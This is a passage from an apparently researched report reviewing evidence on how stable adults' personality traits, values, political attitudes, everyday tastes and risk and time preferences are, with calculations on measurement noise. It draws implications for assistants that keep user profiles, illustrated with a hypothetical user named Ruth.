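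The two analyses also treat survey years differently. Average scores on all five traits in the German panel dropped between 2005 and 2009, which Schimmack attributes to the period or to people answering the questionnaire a second time. In Wright and colleagues' model, much of such a drop would count as an effect of the survey year rather than of age. This explanation works less well for conscientiousness, which fell mostly after 2013.

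Both analyses rely on self-ratings, and people may describe themselves more favourably as they get older. In Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* for Wright and colleagues' article, a reviewer pointed out that age differences tend to be smaller when other people do the rating. Wright and colleagues replied that the same bias should affect self-esteem and life satisfaction, so it wouldn't explain why personality changes as much as those do. They added that in the study the reviewer had cited, ratings by other people showed smaller age differences for 17 facets of personality but not for 13 others, and conscientiousness rose just as much. Their reply supports the comparison between personality and other characteristics, but self-ratings could still overstate the absolute amount of change.

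### How much individuals differ

Aaron Peikert, another reviewer for Communications Psychology, objected that averages can't show how much people change, because gains and losses cancel out. Wright and colleagues answered that their study was about average trajectories and what people believe about them. They revised the model to let each person have a different typical level, but not a different rate of change. The journal's statistics adviser thought this sidestepped the main problem, though Wright and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in the article.

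Correlations between people's scores over time can be used to estimate roughly how much individuals change, which the averages don't show. Suppose that true scores six years apart, free of measurement error, correlate at .75. If the spread of scores stays the same, individual changes have an SD of √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.7 of the original SD. Roughly one person in six would then move by at least one SD in either direction. The average for conscientiousness, the trait with the most cumulative change, would move by at most 0.15 SD over the same six years.

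*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, a meta-analysis of 229 longitudinal studies with 230,492 people, measured how much people differ in the way their personalities change. These changes differed significantly between people on every trait, most on neuroticism and least on openness and agreeableness. The differences were largest in childhood and shrank in young adulthood, but they never disappeared. The age at which they were smallest ranged from 30 to 75, depending on the trait, so there is no single age after which a user's profile is safe to keep.

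The differences were also larger over longer intervals. Measurement error can't easily explain this, because it adds about the same amount to a change score whether the two tests are one year apart or ten. The result also counts against set-point theories, which hold that people drift from a personal level and then return to it. If they always returned quickly, the differences wouldn't be larger over longer intervals. The meta-analysis also found more variation for narrow facets, though their scores are usually noisier.

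Change is much harder to tell from noise over a single year. *The base-rate and longer-term relevance of year-to-year change in personality traits* (Roemer, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) used annual data on 7,005 Germans over up to six years. About 20% of year-to-year changes were at least one SD, about fifty times the yearly change in the averages. Increases and decreases were equally common, so they cancelled out in the group averages.

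Measurement error alone could produce a figure like that. If nobody changed and the questionnaire had a reliability of .70, the differences between people's two scores would have an SD of √(2 × 0.30), or 0.77, and 20% of people would appear to move by at least one SD. With a reliability of .80, 11% would. The short Big Five scales in Wright and colleagues' panels had average reliabilities between .64 and .71, so .70 is a realistic assumption for a large survey.

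Still, Roemer and colleagues found that while much of the change faded in later years, part of it remained, especially after large decreases. Noise shouldn't have lasting effects, so some of the change was probably real. For every trait except agreeableness, a change in one year also helped predict the person's longer-term direction. A sudden drop like Ruth's is therefore worth rechecking, since it may be an error, the effect of a bad year or the start of a lasting change.

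*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found that 74% to 95% of medical students, depending on the trait, had no change between the first and sixth years that clearly exceeded measurement error. Neuroticism fell reliably for 19% and rose for 7%, while agreeableness rose for 14% and fell for 1%. Extraversion fell for 5% and rose for 4%, not far above the 2.5% in each direction expected by chance at the usual threshold. The test detects only large changes, so many of the other students may have changed by smaller amounts.

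The students' conscientiousness also fell by 0.25 SD on average, at an age when it is expected to rise. Anglin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, found a similar fall over a few months. They tested 362 American students at the start of the autumn semester and retested 282 of them two thirds of the way through. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness had all fallen, along with well-being, social support and healthy habits. The students may have been tired and overworked rather than less organised in any lasting way, so the time of year when a user fills in a questionnaire could affect their scores more than a year of ageing does.

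### Life events and deliberate change

Major life events are the obvious candidates for explaining why some people change more than others. A new job or a new baby brings new demands, people adjust their behaviour to meet them, and repeated behaviour may become a habit and eventually a trait. The evidence for this is surprisingly weak. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compared four recent reviews and found no effect that appeared in all of them. Only five appeared in at least three:

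- Starting work: higher conscientiousness
- Starting work: lower neuroticism
- Divorce: higher openness
- Divorce: higher agreeableness
- Starting a new relationship: higher extraversion

Two of the reviews reported opposite effects of a new relationship on agreeableness. The most recent of the four, which analysed seven large panels with 196,256 people, found only small effects. In one of the meta-analyses, two thirds of the studies had no comparison group of people who hadn't experienced the event, so ordinary ageing could be mistaken for an effect of marriage or a first job. None of its 89 samples included ratings by anyone other than the participants.

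Oeltjen and Kandler tried to do better by following 623 people over three waves, two years apart, with ratings from up to three acquaintances each. They found several effects, but these depended on the person's age and gender, how they saw the event, how long ago it happened, whether it had happened before and who did the rating. They suggest this is why earlier studies contradicted one another. That may be right, but with so many possible combinations and only 623 people, some effects would probably appear by chance, so other researchers would need to replicate them.

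An assistant that learns of a user's divorce therefore has no good reason to raise her agreeableness score. The divorce may well have changed her needs and preferences, but it could have shifted her traits in either direction.

People also try to change their personalities on purpose, for example with smartphone programmes that aim to reduce neuroticism. Roemer and colleagues say recent trials appear to show that traits can change quickly and substantially, while Wright and colleagues call the evidence promising but initial. Wright and colleagues also say that the year-to-year changes in their averages, of up to about 0.1 SD, are in line with those in studies of deliberate change. A change of that size can matter in a large group, but for one user it would be 0.07 points on a five-point questionnaire, far too little to distinguish from noise.

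Results from structured programmes may not carry over to what people do on their own. Wright and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Krämer, Asselmann and others found no association between using self-help products and personality change over two years. People in a trial also know which trait they are supposed to change, which may influence how they rate themselves afterwards.

The natural changes in the panels are weak evidence for or against people's ability to change their personality deliberately. As Peikert pointed out, older people have more health problems, but that doesn't mean it is easy to make everyone healthy. The statistics adviser raised the same concern about a later draft, and the published article says that natural change is neither necessary nor sufficient for deliberate change. The article also cites evidence that people who believe change is feasible are more successful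 at it. A user who thinks her personality is fixed may therefore be less likely to change it, as well as less likely to notice if it changes.

### What people believe about their own stability

In the other half of their research, Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90, from 0 (not at all) to 11 (a lot). The five traits averaged 5.4 and were among the seven lowest-rated characteristics. As a group, the traits scored 0.86 SD below each person's typical rating, while finances scored 0.69 SD above it.

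People's ratings of change were partly accurate, correlating at .59 with actual net change and .55 with cumulative change across the 24 characteristics in both studies. But people ranked all five traits as more stable, relative to the other characteristics, than they were in the panel data. With only the American panels, which match the raters' nationality, the correlation with cumulative change fell to about zero, although these panels also give the least reliable estimates.

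The ratings have no unit, so we can tell only that people ranked personality change too low, not whether they underestimated its absolute size. They rated extraversion as the most stable characteristic, but whether they were wrong depends on the measure. Extraversion had the sixth-largest net change of the 32 characteristics and the 25th-largest cumulative change.

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. They seemed to accept that they had changed in the past but to believe that they had now mostly stopped changing.

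The comparison relies on memory, so if people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap could appear even when the predictions are accurate. Retesting people ten years later would avoid this problem, but measurement error would make their two questionnaire scores differ even if nobody had changed.

The predictions may also be more reasonable than they look. Suppose Ruth is sure she will change over the next ten years but doesn't know whether she will become more outgoing or less. Her best single guess is still her current score. She can therefore predict no change even though she expects to change, because she doesn't know the direction.

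That defence is weaker where change has a known direction, and people know some of these directions. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek, 2022), the changes people perceived in themselves followed meta-analytic estimates for emotional stability, openness and both parts of extraversion, but not for agreeableness or conscientiousness. According to Wright and colleagues, the same study found that people expect others to change more than they will themselves, for example by becoming more conscientious and less outgoing. People can't all change less than others do, so some of these expectations must be wrong.

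Wright and colleagues suggest that many people believe in a constant "true self" and attribute changes to their circumstances. Ruth might say she stays home because of the night shifts and still call herself outgoing. She could be right, but she could also keep calling herself outgoing after she has moved to day shifts and still turns down invitations.

None of these studies observed people who had a stored profile to correct, so their implication for assistants is indirect. Ruth would probably mention a new job or diet, which has a definite beginning, but she could lose interest in company gradually. If she thinks of being outgoing as part of who she is, she has little reason to check whether that line in her profile is still true. Asking her directly whether her personality has changed may not help much. Wright and colleagues cite research in which people's sense of how they had changed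 matched their test scores, but among the students Nguyen and colleagues followed, self-reported changes were unrelated to the changes that friends and relatives reported. Asking about something specific and recent, such as how often she went out with friends last month, would probably work better.

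## How stable personal values are

Adults' values are probably about as stable as their personality traits, although the questionnaires for values are noisier. Values change most in people's twenties and thirties and more slowly after that. Answers to questions about politics and morality often differ from one survey to the next, but most of these changes don't last. About two of a middle-aged user's three most important values will typically still be in the top three twelve years later.

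### The claim that values settle early

Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, who each developed a widely used values questionnaire, assumed that values stay stable after about age 25. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values while growing up, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) calls lifelong stability from early adulthood the consensus view but says there is little evidence for it. Most earlier studies had either surveyed people of different ages once or followed the same people for only a short time.

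Where researchers have retested adults, people have mostly kept their rank relative to others. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their values highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at age 50 and less so afterwards. Conservation is one of four groups into which researchers often combine Schwartz's values:

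- Conservation: security, conformity, tradition
- Openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and often hedonism
- Self-enhancement: achievement, power
- Self-transcendence: benevolence, universalism

*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) reports on the Life and Time study, which surveyed 864 Americans aged 18 to 63 up to four times, about a year apart. Its eight scales, which differ from Schwartz's, measured how far people put their own interests ahead of other people's, for example by being materialistic. Over three years, people's ranks on these scales were nearly as stable as their ranks on personality traits.

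The table gives retest correlations for Schwartz's values. The first two rows are averages from short studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu reviewed in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024). The Australian figures come from Lake and colleagues. The figures for teenagers come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* by Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), and the Dutch figures come from *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022).

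| Sample | What people did | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short studies | Various questionnaires | 6 weeks | .75 |
| Short studies | Various questionnaires | 1 to 2 years | .56 |
| 2,875 Australians, average age 54 | Chose the most and least important values | 2 years | .55 (.42 to .75) |
| 465 high-school students, aged 15 to 18 | Compared themselves with people in short descriptions | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
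| 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 | Rated ideals such as "an exciting life" | 1 year | .54 |
| Same Dutch people | Same | 3 years | .53 |
| Same Dutch people | Same | 12 years | .44 |

The Dutch correlation was .54 after one year and .44 after twelve. If real change had caused the low one-year figure and continued at that rate, the correlation would have been close to zero after twelve years. So most of the gap between .54 and a perfect correlation must come from measurement error or passing moods.

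Leijen and colleagues report reliabilities between .62 and .78 for the seven values they measured with more than one question. Correcting the twelve-year correlations for unreliability gives estimates from .58 for benevolence to .70 for self-direction, averaging .65. These are probably too low, because passing moods count as real differences in this kind of reliability. If we use the one-year correlation as the reliability instead, the corrected correlation is .44/.54, or about .82. That is probably too high, because every real change within a year then counts as noise. Schimmack's estimates for personality in Germany imply a noise-free correlation of about .68 after twelve years, which is between the .65 and .82 estimated for values.

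Young adults' ranks were less stable. The average uncorrected correlation over twelve years was .34 among Millennials (average age 21 at the start), .47 among baby boomers, and .40 in the oldest generation. The Millennial figure is uncertain because only 106 participants were Millennials, but it fits the evidence that personality is also less stable early in life.

Lake and colleagues tested values and traits in the same people, and traits looked clearly more stable, with an average correlation of .75, compared with .55 for values. But each trait score combined answers to four statements, while each value score relied on a single phrase that appeared in several choices, so some of the difference is probably measurement noise.

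They also argue that people hold more firmly to values that are important to them. They used quantile correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores are related at different points of the distribution. For power over resources, the estimated correlation was .25 at the 20th percentile and .92 at the 80th. Averaged over all 20 values, it was .77 at the 80th percentile, about the same as for traits. Benevolence and security didn't clearly follow the pattern.

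That would suit a profile that lists only a user's top values, but the method fits lines through everyone's scores rather than singling out people with high ones. The line for the 80th percentile follows the upper part of the scatter. Most people rate power low, so their scores bunch together at the bottom in both years, while the scores of the rest spread out. This alone can make the upper line steeper than the lower one. Bunching could also explain the exceptions, benevolence and security, because they were the most important values in the sample and their scores would bunch near the top.

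Other people's descriptions of someone's values seem to be stable too. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reports that these descriptions changed no more over three years than people's descriptions of their own values. But stable descriptions aren't necessarily accurate, because an acquaintance may keep an old impression of someone who has changed.

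### Ageing, generations and events

Average values change in adulthood. Leijen and colleagues followed four Dutch generations from 2008 to 2020. Millennials came to care more about security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and less about stimulation and power. Generation X and baby boomers changed less, and the oldest generation, born before 1946, hardly changed. Hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change significantly in any generation.

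As with personality, differences in values between age groups can come from ageing or from when people were born. Younger Dutch generations valued hedonism more than older ones, but no generation's average changed much over twelve years, so the difference seems to come from when people were born.

Differences in stimulation, the value placed on an exciting life, look more like an effect of age. Scores are relative to each person's average rating, so a negative score means that a value matters less to that person than most. Millennials started at −0.38. At the rate of change that Leijen and colleagues estimated, they would have reached roughly −0.95 by 2020, when they were 33 on average. Generation X averaged −0.79 in 2008, at 37. So by their early thirties, Millennials apparently cared no more about an exciting life than Generation X had at a similar age.

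Events during the study are a third possible cause. Security rose and stimulation fell in the three younger generations at the same time, and Leijen and colleagues mention the financial crisis, fear of terrorism and the refugee crisis as possible reasons. These would affect people of all ages, though not necessarily equally. The strong change among Millennials could result from ageing, greater sensitivity to events, or both.

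Leijen and colleagues concluded that adults' values depend mainly on their generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel and found few differences between generations, but they found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood. Several choices in the analysis could explain the disagreement.

Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who started. This group was older and slightly better educated. People who stay in a panel for twelve years may also have unusually steady lives or values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used all the available answers from 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. They compared ten birth cohorts instead of four generations and let the rate of change depend on a person's age when they joined. Because the panel kept recruiting new members, people born at different times had joined at the same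 age, which makes the effects of ageing easier to separate from those of generation.

They also left out the 2020 survey because of the pandemic, and adjusted for economic growth and unemployment. These steps remove some effects of historical events, but not those of events such as the refugee crisis. Their study is better evidence on whether values change after 25, because it has far more people and less selective dropout. It is less conclusive about why values change, because an event that gradually moved everyone's values in the same direction could still look like ageing.

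Smallenbroek and colleagues also found changes in values in Germany. They followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, starting at an average age of 28. They also used 26 years of data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, whose members were 21 on average at the start. In both groups, all four broad values changed up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important, and self-enhancement became less important. Openness to change fell in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

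The German participants were all born within about a decade of each other, so the study can't separate the effects of aging from those of changes in the country over the same period. The national panel's questions were also only loosely related to Schwartz's values. Its two questions for conservation asked about a happy partnership and having children. A 35-year-old may rate having children as more important than a 21-year-old does without caring more about tradition or social order.

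A study can even find that people change in the opposite direction from what age differences suggest. In New Zealand, older people rated conservation higher than younger people did, but individuals' ratings of it fell over three years, according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary. Ratings of the other three broad values fell too. Participants may have given lower ratings in later surveys without changing their priorities, since it is hard to see how all values could lose priority at once. Studies that measure each value relative to the others avoid this problem.

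Broad value categories can also hide changes that cancel out. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a survey, led by Andrés Gvirtz, of 80,814 people. Within conformity, older people placed more importance on respect but less on behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping. The survey tested each person only once, so these differences could be generational rather than a result of aging. Still, a note that a user "values conformity" may be too vague to describe that user at both 30 and 60.

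### Whether changed opinions last

Sociologists have had a similar dispute about personal culture, which includes attitudes, beliefs and habits as well as values. On the settled dispositions account, young people acquire a lasting tendency to answer a question in a certain way. Events may push their answers up or down, but the answers later drift back to this baseline. On the active updating account, new experiences change the baseline itself, and people keep their new answer until something else changes it.

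The two accounts make different predictions about people who change their answer. Suppose someone supports a policy in 2006 and opposes it in 2008. If the change was temporary, her answer in 2010 is equally likely to match either of the earlier ones. If she updated her view, she will probably still be opposed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a test with three waves of data:

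expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent one. A φ of .5 means that both earlier answers are equally informative, as they should be if people have settled dispositions. A φ of 1 means that the first answer adds no information once we know the second. The constant α absorbs any shift that everyone shares, so the test can't detect a change of opinion across the whole population.

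Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times over four years. For 75 questions, or about 40%, they found no evidence of updating. Most of the others had a φ only slightly above .5.

One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because the 129 includes half of any people who had really changed. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, 37 people changed for good, which is 1.6%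 of the sample and still a minority of the 257.

People can have a settled disposition without a firm opinion. Their answers about how much the government should spend on particular things were inconsistent, but mostly varied around the same level. Views on abortion were much more consistent.

A second study, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), analysed the same questions separately in each of the survey's three panels. The settled account fitted better in 71% of 536 cases, the updating account fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Part of the increase from 40% to 71% probably comes from splitting the data, since a small number of lasting changes is harder to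 detect in a smaller sample.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, objected that four years is too short and used panels that ran for up to 36 years. His model gives each person a starting point and lets their views move from it in a straight line. According to the summary by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, the results favoured this model of gradual lasting change for 297 of 428 questions (69%), settled dispositions for 112 (26%), and active updating in Kiley and Vaisey's sense for none. But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 SD over ten years.

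These shares seem to conflict mainly because each study tested for any lasting change at all, which a study with enough people and enough years will nearly always find. Edelmann and colleagues instead estimated how much lasting change there was, using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variance in answers, lasting change for 3% to 8%, and noise or temporary change for most of the rest. With the noise left out, lasting change made up 9.4% of the variance for the median question and at most 26% for any question.

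That supports Kiley and Vaisey's view that differences between adults mostly predate the surveys. It is weaker evidence that a given adult won't change. People's views differ so much to begin with that even a considerable change in one person can look small. The method also assumes that people's views change in a straight line, so if someone changes her mind for five years and then changes it back, much of that change will count as noise.

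How long an opinion lasts depends on its subject. Kiley and Vaisey found that views on gender, race and civil liberties were mostly settled by adulthood. Evidence of lasting change in whether people call themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. People rarely changed their political party, but those changes tended to last. Edelmann and colleagues found more lasting change in party and ideology than in most views about the role of government, especially among Americans without a college degree.

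People can also change their minds when an issue becomes prominent. During the study, leading Democrats, including Barack Obama, came out in favour of gay marriage, and many Americans made lasting changes in their own views. Support for legalising marijuana also grew, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Some questions, such as whether people trust the current administration, are about something that itself changes. An assistant should expect an old answer to such a question to be wrong after an election, even if the user's political views haven't changed.

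Major life events do little to change a user's political views. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested whether these views change after marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment or retirement. Keskintürk used 40 measures from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and compared changes in people who went through an event with changes in people who hadn't. None of the six events had a substantial effect at any age. Education may have a larger effect. Edelmann and colleagues cite an estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts people's moral relativism by about 0.2 SD, compared with people who have no college degree.

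For most attitudes, Kiley and Vaisey found that an answer from two years ago predicts a person's current view no better than one from four years ago. So, as with personality scores, an average of several old answers is usually a better guide than the latest one. Extrapolating a trend may not help much. Using British panel data, *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change* reports that allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of people's answers to several questions.

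### Whether a person's top values stay the same

Whether someone's top values stay the same depends on profile stability, which Leijen and colleagues measured by correlating the order of each person's nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020. The median correlation was .70 overall and .72 among baby boomers, but only .51 among Millennials. A quarter of the whole sample had correlations below .47, and a few people had almost completely reversed the order of their values.

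These studies don't report how often people's top three values stayed the same, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that scores follow a bell curve and all nine values are equally stable. With a correlation of .70, people would keep an average of about two of their top three values after twelve years, and around one person in four would keep all three. With the Millennials' correlation of .51, the average would be about 1.7, and around one person in ten would keep all three. By chance, people would keep an average of one.

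Part of this reshuffling is measurement error. Two of the nine values were each measured with a single question, and a small error can swap someone's third and fourth values. People's real priorities are therefore more stable than estimated. But an assistant's record of a user's values also contains errors, so it would be unwise to assume an old top three is more accurate than this estimate.

Some of this stability reflects priorities that most people share. Nearly everyone ranks benevolence high and power low, so even two strangers' rankings will usually be somewhat similar. Researchers can remove the average ranking to check how stable each person's distinctive priorities are. Vecchione and colleagues followed teenagers for three years and found an average correlation of .66 for the whole profile but only .45 for the distinctive part. Leijen and colleagues didn't make this adjustment, so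 their figures probably overstate how stable adults' distinctive priorities are.

The note that Ruth "puts security ahead of adventure" is therefore unlikely to go out of date. In the Dutch sample, security averaged 0.40 and stimulation −0.95 in 2008, and the gap grew over the next twelve years in the three younger generations. But an assistant that knew nothing about Ruth could have guessed this. A note that she puts security ahead of self-direction would be more informative, because those two values had almost the same average and people differ on which comes first. It would also be more likely to go out of date, since a small change in either value could reverse the order.

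## How stable everyday tastes and economic preferences are

There is far less evidence on how long everyday tastes last than on traits or values. The most relevant study followed 160 people for three months, and some of the changes it counted were probably noise. Economists and psychologists have more data on how willing people are to take risks and to wait for a reward. People answer the same question about these preferences fairly consistently, but their answers to different questions about the same preference often disagree.

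Personalized assistants rely mostly on users' tastes, not their personality traits. Knowing that a user is vegetarian affects every recipe, and knowing that she wants short answers affects every reply, but her extraversion score rarely affects an answer. Long-term studies of personality traits don't cover food, tone, format or planning habits, and they usually measure people years apart. Economic preferences and personality scores are only weakly related, so we can't assume that preferences are as stable as traits.

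### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times, about two weeks apart, for *HorizonBench*, a test of whether language models notice that a simulated user's preference has changed. They needed realistic rates of change for the simulated users. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as a liking for spicy food, crowds or hard exercise. Others were closer to values, such as seeking recognition or making personal sacrifices to help others. The full dataset has 83,024 ratings.

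Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and listed and rated six preferences it might affect. Someone planning her first camping trip might list that she likes early mornings and quiet places. At the next survey, she would report whether she had gone and rate the same six preferences again.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this rule, 17.5% of 470 events that had happened or were under way changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved that far changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

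The result depends heavily on the three-point threshold. With a one-point threshold, 69.6% of events would count, and with a four-point threshold only 6.6% would. A one-point move could mean that someone hesitated between "like" and "strongly like" on both occasions. A four-point move always crosses the neutral midpoint, for example from liking something to disliking it, and most hesitation wouldn't explain a change that large.

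### How much of the change could be noise

The 17.5% has no baseline. The calculation leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed, so it can't tell us how often ratings would have moved without an event. We can get a rough idea by assuming that nobody's tastes changed and that the errors in the six ratings are independent. If each rating has a probability p of moving by three points or more through error alone, the share of events that count is:

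1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − p⁶

The subtracted terms cover the events in which none, one or all six of the ratings move. We can estimate p by assuming that ratings have an SD of 1.5 points and correlate at .7 over two weeks. The differences between first and second ratings then have an SD of 1.5 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 1.2 points. If these differences are normally distributed and anything over 2.5 points rounds up to three, p is about 3% and noise alone would make about 1% of events count.

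But if the SD is 1.7 and the correlation is .6, p is 10% and the share of events rises to 11%. The table compares both sets of assumptions with the actual results.

| Ratings must move by at least | Actual share of events | Noise only (SD 1.5, correlation .7) | Noise only (SD 1.7, correlation .6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 89% | 83% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 34% | 63% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 1% | 11% |
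| 4 points | 6.6% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The noisier assumptions are probably more realistic. In the meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, measures that ask people how willing they are to take risks had an average reliability of .61, and most were single questions, like the ratings here. If the correlation were only .5, with an SD of 1.7, noise alone would make about 20% of events count, which is more than the actual figure.

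Still, independent errors can't explain the whole pattern. If errors were independent, each rating would need about a 13% chance of moving three points to produce a share of 17.5%, and the events that counted would average 2.2 such ratings. They actually averaged 2.6, so large changes were concentrated in particular events. This could be because some events really changed people's tastes, or because some participants were careless or in an unusual mood at one of the surveys and gave odd answers to several questions at once.

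The released data could help separate these explanations. Participants also re-rated preferences linked to plans that fell through. Those ratings would provide the missing baseline, although people whose plans fall through may differ from those whose plans go ahead. Later surveys also included the preferences linked to an event. If a camping trip really changed someone's tastes, her new ratings should last, whereas changes caused by errors or moods should fade within a survey or two.

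The study's design probably made change look more common than it is for a typical preference. Participants chose six preferences that they thought the event might affect, and may then have felt that they ought to report a change. Even so, in the events that counted, fewer than half of the six ratings moved by three points or more. So if Ruth takes up running, an assistant has reason to doubt its notes about her mornings and meals, but most of those notes will probably still be right.

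It is also unclear how far the results apply to other people. The 159 participants whose ages the paper lists were all under 40. Of the whole group, 80% were single and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Rating things for a living could make people more careful than most or quicker to click through a survey. Traits and values are less stable in young adults, and tastes may be too, but this study had too few older people to check.

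Larger changes in circumstances may affect tastes more than a planned outing does. *It's complicated* (2026) used three household panels, including a Dutch and a Spanish one, to test whether people have the same consumption preferences when single as when living in a couple. It found evidence against stable preferences in all three. Purchases are less likely than ratings to reflect careless answers, but a couple's purchases also reflect a compromise between two people. Ruth might eat more or fewer meat-free meals after moving in with someone whose tastes differ from hers, and her shopping alone wouldn't show whether her own tastes had changed.

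### Predicting one's own tastes

Asking users how long a preference will last may not help much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argued in 2003 that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their current ones, a tendency they called projection bias. For example, someone who has just worked a week of night shifts may turn down an invitation for next month because they can't imagine wanting company by then. Projection bias can operate over hours or weeks, whereas the similar end-of-history illusion concerns change over a decade.

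The participants in the 13-week study also predicted their own ratings for every later survey. Li and colleagues suggest using these predictions to test for projection bias, which should make predicted ratings change less over time than actual ones. As with the end-of-history illusion, though, measurement error could produce the same result, because ratings vary even when tastes don't. A better test would take tastes that shifted in the same direction for many people and check whether those people had predicted too small a shift.

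### Willingness to take risks

Risk preference is the best-studied economic preference, and how stable it appears depends heavily on how it is measured. Bagaïni and colleagues combined 358 measures of it from panels covering 579,114 people and sorted them into the three kinds shown in the table. The last column is the average correlation between different measures of the same kind.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Correlation with others of its kind |
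|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Rating one's own willingness to take risks | .61 | .41 |
| Frequency | Number of cigarettes smoked in the last 30 days | .60 | .21 |
| Behavioural | Choosing between gambles in an experiment | .25 | .20 |

People's self-reported attitudes to risk are nearly as stable as their personality scores, and are most stable in middle age. Their choices in experiments are much less consistent, and noise accounts for three quarters of the differences between people's scores. When people report how often they do risky things, the reliability of their answers varies widely by topic, with .91 for smoking and .18 for ethical risks. People can count how much they smoke, and smoking is addictive, so its stability may have little to do with a taste for risk.

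Different kinds of measures correlate with each other at only about .1 or less. Noise explains only part of this weak agreement. If propensity and behavioural measures have reliabilities of .61 and .25, correcting a correlation of .1 for noise raises it to only about .26. So a user who calls herself cautious could well make bold choices in an experiment, even if both measurements were free of noise.

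An assistant that combines evidence from several sources might conclude too readily that a user has changed. Suppose Ruth is listed as "cautious" in her profile because she once called herself that, and two years later she asks for help buying shares in a single company. Her request is weak evidence that she has become less cautious, because people who call themselves cautious often make choices like this.

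An earlier review, *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015), collected correlations from studies that measured people's risk preferences more than once, mostly in experiments. In studies with at least 100 people, the correlations ranged from .13 to .55. Correlations over several years were not systematically lower than those over weeks. As with the Dutch value scores, this suggests that much of the inconsistency was measurement noise rather than change over time. But the studies differed in so many other ways that the review could easily have missed a modest effect of time.

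Chuang and Schechter also warn that the published correlations may be too high, because researchers who find no stability are less likely to write up or publish their results. Their concern is supported by their own panel in rural Paraguay, where villagers' choices in risk experiments had correlations close to zero over almost a decade. The villagers' survey answers about social preferences, such as trust and generosity, were very stable. Changes in income, illness and theft didn't explain the unstable choices. Half of the villagers had five years of schooling or less, and the experiments may have confused them.

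### Willingness to wait

Researchers usually measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. People who give up more to avoid waiting discount the future more steeply. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 39 samples of people who took these tests, or similar ones with uncertain rewards, more than once. The average correlation between test and retest was .67, and average scores hardly changed. Results were most consistent when the participants were adults, the reward was money, and the retest came within a month.

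*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, by Meier and Sprenger, compares individuals' choices in 2007 and 2008. The experiment took place at a centre in Boston that helped people on low incomes with their tax returns. Participants made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and one in ten was paid according to one of their choices. The 203 people who came back and answered consistently made the same choice both times in 73% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the two years was .46.

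From these choices, Meier and Sprenger calculated two numbers for each person, using a standard model:

X = β × δᵐ × 50

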